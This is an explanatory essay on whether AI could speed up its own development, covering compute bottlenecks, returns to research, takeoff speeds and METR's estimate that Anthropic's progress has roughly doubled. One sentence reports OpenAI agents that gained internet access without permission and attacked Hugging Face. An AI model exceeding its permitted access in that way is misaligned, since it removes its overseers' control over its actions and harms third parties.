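Once AI can do research, researchers may stop being scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 to do a researcher's daily work. The company could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's AI. But it would have no more chips than before for testing their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson, who himself forecasts fairly fast progress, called this limit one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

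Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour. K and L both start at 1, so Y does too. The weight α measures how much computing power matters at the starting point, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are perfect substitutes if ρ is 1, while research needs some of both if ρ is negative.

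Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. With a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). If α is 0.5, the greatest possible speed-up is 0.5^(−1) = 2 times when ρ is −1, and 0.5^(−5) = 32 times when ρ is −0.2. This table gives the speed-up for smaller increases in labour as well:

| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
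| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times | No limit |

If software progress could at most double in speed, that would rule out anything like an intelligence explosion. A ceiling of 32 times the ordinary speed would allow ten years of ordinary progress in about four months, though a company would need far more than 1,000 times its present labour to get close to that ceiling.

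The ceilings also depend on α. For an AI company with today's chips and a single, very slow researcher, an α of 0.5 and a ρ of −1 would imply that a billion geniuses could only double its output. That is absurd, because such a company is short of researchers and its α should be close to zero. A company that spends its money efficiently should have an α roughly equal to compute's share of its research budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. That implies an α of about two-thirds, which would lower the ceilings from 2 and 32 to 1.5 and 7.6.

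### Measuring how well labour replaces compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how easily labour and compute could replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade, and the paper examines how much more compute per employee the companies used as this happened. A large shift towards compute would suggest that it can easily replace labour.

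Whitfill and Wu report the answer as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and research output has a ceiling. Software progress could then explode only if improvements became easier to find as algorithms got better, which they consider fairly implausible.

Their simpler calculation gave a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, which would mean no ceiling on the speed-up. Their other calculation gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. With the larger of the two margins of error they report, the 95% range extends up to about 0.7. Even that value would limit the speed-up to about 6 times if α is 0.5.

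The two calculations disagree because the simpler one counts raw computing power, while the other counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models grow a thousandfold, a unit of compute costs a tenth as much but a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute during this period. In the simpler calculation, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, while in the other they were spending more on something that had become very expensive, presumably because their researchers couldn't do without it.

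Neither result is reliable. Both are based on only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The results would still hold if the true ratio differed from a third but stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate based on full-size experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-wrote, describes their findings as inconclusive.

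Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, suggest that AI could reduce the need for large experiments by learning more from small ones, moving to methods that use less compute, or finding improvements by reasoning alone. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a number for how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn from it, but they hold it constant. If AI researchers kept improving it, the same chips could run a growing number of useful experiments. More efficient training wouldn't help in the same way, because it improves the company's largest model as much as its experiments, and the experiments have to keep up with that model.

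AI companies could collect better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly assigning extra compute to some teams and extra labour to others, or at least asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as much of each.

Research tasks that only people can do would limit the speed-up too. If AI learns to do half of them, the maximum speed-up doubles, but running more copies of the same AI doesn't raise it, because the copies can't do those tasks either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which gives a company more AI labour from the same chips, from capability, which reduces the share of tasks that need a person. Its model leaves out another possible limit, a shortage of compute for experiments.

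### Ideas that get harder to find

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues studied how much research it takes to keep technology improving. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. They also found falling returns to research in farming and medicine.

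Falling returns to research don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because returns can fall a long way and still be high enough. The 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times. That gives chips a ratio r of about 5 in the growth model, where progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. However, Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment. In a software explosion only labour would grow, so r would be lower.

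In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so predicting one requires very good evidence. He argues that falling returns, bottlenecks and physical limits make such growth less likely. He also observes that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady gains at tasks such as chess and weather prediction. If AI works the same way, each doubling of software quality might add only a small, fixed amount of intelligence.

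Whether a fixed gain is small depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points always means odds of about ten to one, so a player whose rating rises steadily has exponentially rising odds of beating a given opponent. For AI, what matters is how much each gain adds to research, which a chess rating or a benchmark score alone doesn't measure. Thorstad's argument is also strongest against growth that continues for a very long time, but an acceleration that produced ten years of progress and then stopped might be enough for superintelligence.

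Direct estimates of r for AI are compatible with either outcome. Chan and colleagues use Epoch AI's figures for three areas of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide, and only one lies entirely above 1. The lowest value in any range is 0.38, at which progress would fade quickly.

They calculate from the average of these estimates that progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. Software quality takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The calculation sets λ, the exponent for research effort in the growth equation, to 1.40, so twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. That λ is unusually high, since it is normally below 1. If λ is 0.7 and r stays the same, progress takes about 32 months to become ten times as fast, so the timing could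 be wrong by a factor of two even if r is known. The calculation also leaves out the initial jump in speed when AI takes over, which would make everything happen sooner.

Past data may overstate r because computing power was growing at the same time. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, help large models much more than small ones. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have found fewer such improvements or gained less from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them.

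The time needed to produce each new generation of AI is another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that progress can't become infinite by a particular date unless that time falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second four times, the third eight times, and so on. After a year, AI would be 1,024 times as good as at the start, and growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite. Ord's result is a good reason to distrust models in which progress becomes infinite on a particular date. It is much weaker evidence against superintelligence within a year or two, which doesn't require infinite growth.

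### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines many of these factors in a single test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a company's chips and staff stopped growing. METR's Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, who released the paper in July 2026 and revised it in September, call this "self-sustaining acceleration."

The feedback in Cunningham and colleagues' model has three links. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. They measure the strength of each link by what percentage a 1% increase in one quantity raises the next, then multiply the three numbers. If the result is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

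For the first link, they use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Research staff and experimental compute also roughly triple each year, so the return to research is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the second, they define capability as the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and past models give a value of about 6.5. They have almost no direct evidence for the third link. It has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must add about 15% to research effort.

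On these figures, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to a model's score. In the past, that gain in efficiency required three times the research effort. The feedback sustains itself if those seven points make the AI good enough to triple the research effort again, with no new staff or chips.

They estimate that it wasn't that strong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers said in a later survey that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A rise in productivity from 1 to 4 times over 16 points is about 9% per point. Seven points would therefore multiply research effort by about 1.9, but it would need to triple.

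The true figure may have been even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour accounts for a third of that effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies the total by about 1.6, which works out to 3% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase as AI improves, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

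The 15% threshold is also uncertain. By one estimate the paper lists, algorithms improve tenfold a year once training after the initial stage is included. If research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the observed 9%. But research inputs may also be growing faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. The finding that feedback was too weak thus depends on figures that could reasonably be about double or half the values used.

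The survey of engineers appeared in April 2026 and the newest figures are from July, so all of these inputs predate METR's November report on Anthropic. In October's polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them twice as productive as Claude Mythos 5 had. At 15% per point, research effort doubles in about four and a half points, so the staff's answers would put Anthropic over the threshold if the internal model scored less than that above Mythos 5. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

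METR's main finding, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining either. The company's computing power was still growing, and self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth. METR also wasn't confident that there were no major bottlenecks, and Infobae reports that METR had changed its mind about them several times.

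Chan and colleagues also write that the gains from AI haven't reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Their source is the July version of the same paper, so this shouldn't count as a separate finding.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think it likely, because AI will be better at some parts of research than others. Suppose training a model consists of two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

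AI agents may use up the easy research ideas faster than people do. In a METR experiment on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This is only weak evidence, because the agents' results come from one run on one problem.

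In a July 2026 note published by METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the evidence for each possible bottleneck wasn't overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Limits outside software

Fast progress in AI research might not produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop of AI improving AI requires only the narrow ones. A company could end up with AI that is superhuman at programming and mathematics but still mediocre at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

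This could easily happen because AI learns fastest where it can check its own work. Checking is much harder in biology than in software, since an experiment may take weeks and give an unclear result. Chan and colleagues add that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, and that people may be unable to provide useful examples for an AI that is already better than they are. However, a narrow system might discover how to learn from very few examples, and its other abilities could then improve quickly too.

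Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who have both worked at Epoch AI, doubt that research will be the main source of AI's effects. In "Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D" (2025), they argue that research and development accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth and is harder to automate than people think. A medical scientist, for example, runs a laboratory, handles equipment and coordinates other people. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so it would probably transform the wider economy before it fully automated science.

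This argument is stronger for medicine than for AI. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first jobs AI takes over, partly because the research has clear measures of success and AI companies have detailed data on how their own staff work.

Broad automation could itself cause growth to accelerate, though through a slower process. Companies spend the money AI earns on chips and data, which they use to build better AI. When Cunningham and colleagues include this process in a version of their model, it can push the feedback over the threshold even if software alone is too weak. But the process depends on factories, power stations and public consent. The researchers cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

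In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even an extremely capable AI would change the world gradually, giving people time to respond. They accept that AI may become much more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give AI, and organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Factories, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

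A superintelligence that can only give advice is less dangerous than one that controls factories, but people don't always decide how much power an AI has. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July gained access to the internet without permission. Slow adoption could also make things worse if it delays protection more than harm. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus and a vaccine that AI helps to design equally fast. The virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good argument that economic change will be slow, but that slowness offers less protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

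### Gradual but still fast

Paul Christiano was for years the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while doubling at the usual rate of around 3% takes more than 20 years.

His main reason was that extremely powerful AI will probably come after AI that is merely very powerful. Many companies want to make money from AI, so if a slightly worse system is possible, someone will usually build and sell it first. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that he and those who expect a sudden jump disagree mostly about what happens before AGI. He thought weaker AI would have transformed the world by then. The company that built the first AGI would then have only a modest lead,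 since its rivals would have systems nearly as good.

Supporters of a fast takeoff often point to human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but people have built cities and visited the Moon. Supporters suggest that AI might also cross some threshold and suddenly become much more useful. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it is unsurprising that they were bad at it and that a fairly small change made a big difference. AI companies constantly work on making their systems useful, so he expects them to find most of the smaller gains along the way.

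A takeoff that is gradual by Christiano's definition can still be very quick. A reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do any human job and its output triples every year, while human output stays at 1. When AI output also reaches 1, the total is 2. A year later AI produces 3 and the total is 4, so the economy has doubled in a year. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced 1/81 and the total was 1.01. The economy almost doubled over those four years, and with a little ordinary growth it would have doubled completely. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff, though AI goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

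If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of the economy would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. AI would have added little more than 12% to the economy over the preceding four years, and most people would have had very little warning. In this example, the boundary between slow and fast is AI output growing about threefold each year.

GDP might also be the wrong thing to watch. AI could give a company or government a decisive military advantage, or escape human control, before it had much effect on economic output. Regulations and slow adoption would delay AI's effect on GDP, but wouldn't necessarily make AI less capable.

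Superintelligence in 2027 would be hard to reconcile with the idea that weaker AI transforms the economy first. World output isn't growing at anything like the 19% a year needed to double it in four years. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the previous three years. The economy might still double over four years before it doubled in one, but only because the effects of superintelligence took years to spread. AI could also have improved steadily inside AI companies, with each model only somewhat better than the last, while people outside saw a sudden change.

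Christiano's own views have moved in this direction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he has long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff, but that by September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two months later, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three.

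## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Before AI can improve itself quickly, it has to be useful to the people who build it. The best evidence on how much it helps comes from Anthropic, where METR staff studied the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They concluded in a report published on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

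### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's work on the estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic also shared test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, counts of code written and internal survey results. METR interviewed about 15 employees on a range of subjects, excluding the most sensitive ones.

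This access had limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and helped analyse it. Anthropic could also remove anything non-public from the report, which ran to about 100 pages before the cuts. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material.

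When METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capabilities index (the AECI), the line became much steeper around October 2025. Scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (METR's 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8), and Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR had expected a smaller acceleration. Returns to research tend to fall, and much of AI progress comes from using more compute, so a large acceleration would normally need a large increase in some input.

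METR's overall judgement of a doubling since the period from March 2024 to October 2025 is also based on evidence it couldn't publish. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team, though most members accepted the doubling.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of compute grew every year both before and after October 2025, and steady growth would only have continued the old trend. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

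This leaves AI as the most likely cause, and METR guesses that it accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, or 40% of all current progress. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 comes from dividing the acceleration into factors that multiply together, with everything other than AI contributing a factor of about 1.15.

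Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The published evidence includes interviews with researchers about how AI had changed their work. One said they were finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Others reported early signs of AI doing research on its own in several parts of the training process, but for now it mostly works as an assistant.

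The timing also partly fits, since the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But a better research tool takes months to lead to a better model, so AI that first became really useful in October 2025 can't have contributed much to the models Anthropic finished that autumn. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and thinks AI's share has grown since.

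METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, including a shortage of data, ideas for better algorithms, or chips for training or experiments. It saw no evidence of a serious limit and couldn't rule out much faster progress within six months, but it has low confidence in this part of the assessment. Even if nothing stops progress in the next year, limits could still appear once AI did most of the research.

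### How solid is the doubling?

The estimate of 1.9 depends partly on how METR analysed the scores. Lorica reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, although Rodriguez says almost every version came out at around 2. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, so comparing them could hide some of Anthropic's progress.

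The philosopher Toby Ord also gets about 1.4, by different reasoning. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out. Training compute can grow in large steps even if its average growth rate is steady, and a short period that includes one of those steps will show unusually fast progress.

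dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. A jump at Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the one before it, also fitted the scores well. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was only a jump, but we can't tell from them exactly how much of the rise came from one.

By dprkay's figures, scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15. If the underlying rate is now 1.4 times the old one, or 21 points a year, the jump accounts for the other 8. Those 8 points won't recur next year unless Anthropic does another unusually large training run.

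The estimates so far are:

| Estimate | Acceleration | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | The company's own estimate |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | The company's own estimate, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones |
| METR, other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different ways of analysing the scores |
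| METR, all developers | 1.4 | Models from other companies as well |
| Ord | 1.4 | A one-time jump at Mythos |
| dprkay | 1.63 | A one-time jump at Mythos |
| METR, overall judgement | 2 (1.3 to 3) | All the evidence, including what Anthropic removed |

All of these are above 1, so the dispute is about the size of the acceleration, which greatly affects what someone should conclude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong. But if the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3, which is at the top of the range he expected.

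Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, replies to Ord that the test scores are the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. It had expected less at first, so it probably wasn't just confirming what it already believed. But METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it together. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

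It would be wrong to treat the published scores as the whole case, but outsiders can only check that part of it.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index mostly covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have accelerated less. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the true earlier rate was 20% higher than the scores suggest, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

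But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated what models can do in practice. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where test scores haven't risen much faster than before even though AI has begun helping to solve famous open problems.

### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on safety grounds, arguing that details that helped other companies go faster would increase the risks METR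 was worried about.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. One of the policy's thresholds is reached when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By the time that happens, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely.

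In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

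The public statement matched the company's central estimate but gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold. The company based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

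### Why progress speeds up less than labour

The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 refers to how much AI speeds up progress. People often confuse this with labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output. The labour uplift has to be larger, because extra researchers bring no extra chips and duplicate some of each other's work.

A simple assumption is that, with compute fixed, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour:

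pace = c × √L

where L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, L has to rise by a factor of 1.7², or 2.9. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that would be like hiring another 1,900 who were just as good, without buying any more chips.

The square root is only a guess. If labour contributes about a third of research effort, as its share of costs suggests, the pace rises with the cube root instead, and the same acceleration needs 4.9 times the labour. This table uses the low, central and high estimates of AI's contribution that follow from METR's range:

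| Acceleration from AI | Labour needed, square root | Labour needed, cube root |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.7 | 2.9 times | 4.9 times |
| 2.4 | 5.8 times | 14 times |

By the same formula, if the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported were right, and everyone at the company shared it, progress would be 3.5 times as fast under the square root and 2.3 times as fast under the cube root. Both figures are higher than the AI Futures Project's 1.7.

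Delay could explain part of the gap, because scores up to October reflect research from earlier months, when staff were using weaker models. With Claude Mythos 5, they had reported a gain of about 6 times, which gives an acceleration of 2.4, or 1.8 using the cube root. The second figure is close to 1.7, but this is weak confirmation, because nobody knows the right exponent and a different one would not produce a match.

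### Self-reports, trials and code counts

A researcher can also be 12 times as productive on some tasks without doing 12 times as much valuable research. If half of a job goes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. People also use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise do. If someone used to run one analysis a day and now runs 12, the extra 11 are presumably less important.

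METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). The report used a survey of how staff worked with Anthropic's models to help argue that the risk was low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

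METR's distrust of self-reports comes partly from its own experiment. In the first half of 2025, it asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one (METR, 2025). The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

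The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's, but it still helps show how wrong people can be about their own speed. The programmers thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so the programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce Anthropic's figure from 12 to 8, which is still very large. But the error could easily be bigger when people judge changes to a whole job rather than a task they have just finished.

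METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that many developers had become so reliant on AI that they wouldn't work without it, even for a study. They had also changed how they worked, so timing individual tasks no longer measured their output well. METR believes AI's effect on programmers' productivity has improved, but no longer thinks this design can measure it reliably. If the developers who refuse to give up AI are the ones who gain most from it, a trial without them will underestimate the benefit.

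The amount of code engineers produce can be measured without asking them how productive they feel. In "When AI builds itself", Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The increase began in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and became steeper in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

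Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI tends to write longer code than a careful engineer would, and a team may merge code that it later has to replace. If the extra code were as valuable as the old code, and research consisted only of programming, the square-root rule would turn the eightfold increase into a 2.8-fold acceleration. If the extra code were worth only half as much, the acceleration would be twofold. Programming is only part of research, so the true figure should be lower still. The code counts are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with a much smaller one.

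### Has the whole field sped up?

AI progress has accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch links both changes to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Its more formal analysis in April 2026 also pointed to reasoning models.

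That earlier acceleration has lasted about two years, which weakens the argument that only AI could have sustained Anthropic's for one. A new training method can speed up progress for a long time while companies work out how to use it. The case that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration therefore depends mainly on the interviews and the hidden evidence, and less on how long it has lasted.

In September 2026, Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the rate of AI progress hadn't risen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published after METR's report, he looked at the length of research tasks inside OpenAI that AI can complete 80% of the time. Between June and October, this length grew much more slowly than it would have under METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario.

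Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI has. His findings and METR's could both be right, since they concern different companies and different kinds of work. If so, applying Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry would be a mistake.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. Suppose the best models in the field gain 15 points a year, and a company that starts 14 points behind catches up within a year. Its models gain 29 points that year, nearly twice as many, even though the field hasn't sped up. This can't be the full explanation, because Anthropic would have had to start almost a year behind, and its models were already among the best in October 2025. But it could explain part of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check this objection, expecting it to undermine METR's result, but ended up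 convinced by METR. He later suggested that growth in experimental compute explained some of the acceleration.

Revenue provides a rough check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd points out that this apparent acceleration reflects Anthropic's increasing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

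For example, if one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. The industry's growth would stay high only if Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it was the larger of the two, which Todd treats as an open question.

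## Whether test results carry over to real work

People who expect AGI by 2028 usually take rising test scores as a sign that AI will soon be able to do whole jobs, including an AI researcher's. Many people with later dates accept the scores but doubt that they carry over to real work. Test designers choose tasks that they can describe completely and score easily. In most jobs, people also have to decide what is worth doing, remember what a customer wanted months ago, and consistently make few mistakes. METR found that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, but Rodriguez notes that even this finding applies to the kinds of tasks that are easy to measure.

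### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

METR's original time-horizon paper tried to measure how much its tasks differed from real work by giving them a messiness score out of 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's results were fairly similar for tidier and messier tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but that comparison doesn't cover the upper half of the scale. In one of the task sets, every task came with complete instructions and a simple scoring formula, and the AI never had to deal with another person.

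GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, covered a wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals, and that the win rate of OpenAI's models had risen from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. But the models did best when the brief contained everything they needed, and seemed weaker in occupations where people build connections slowly or have to work out what a client really wants.

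In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined GDPval and two similar benchmarks. They expect AI to become more useful in real work as scores on these tests improve. But they think high scores wouldn't show that AI could automate a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

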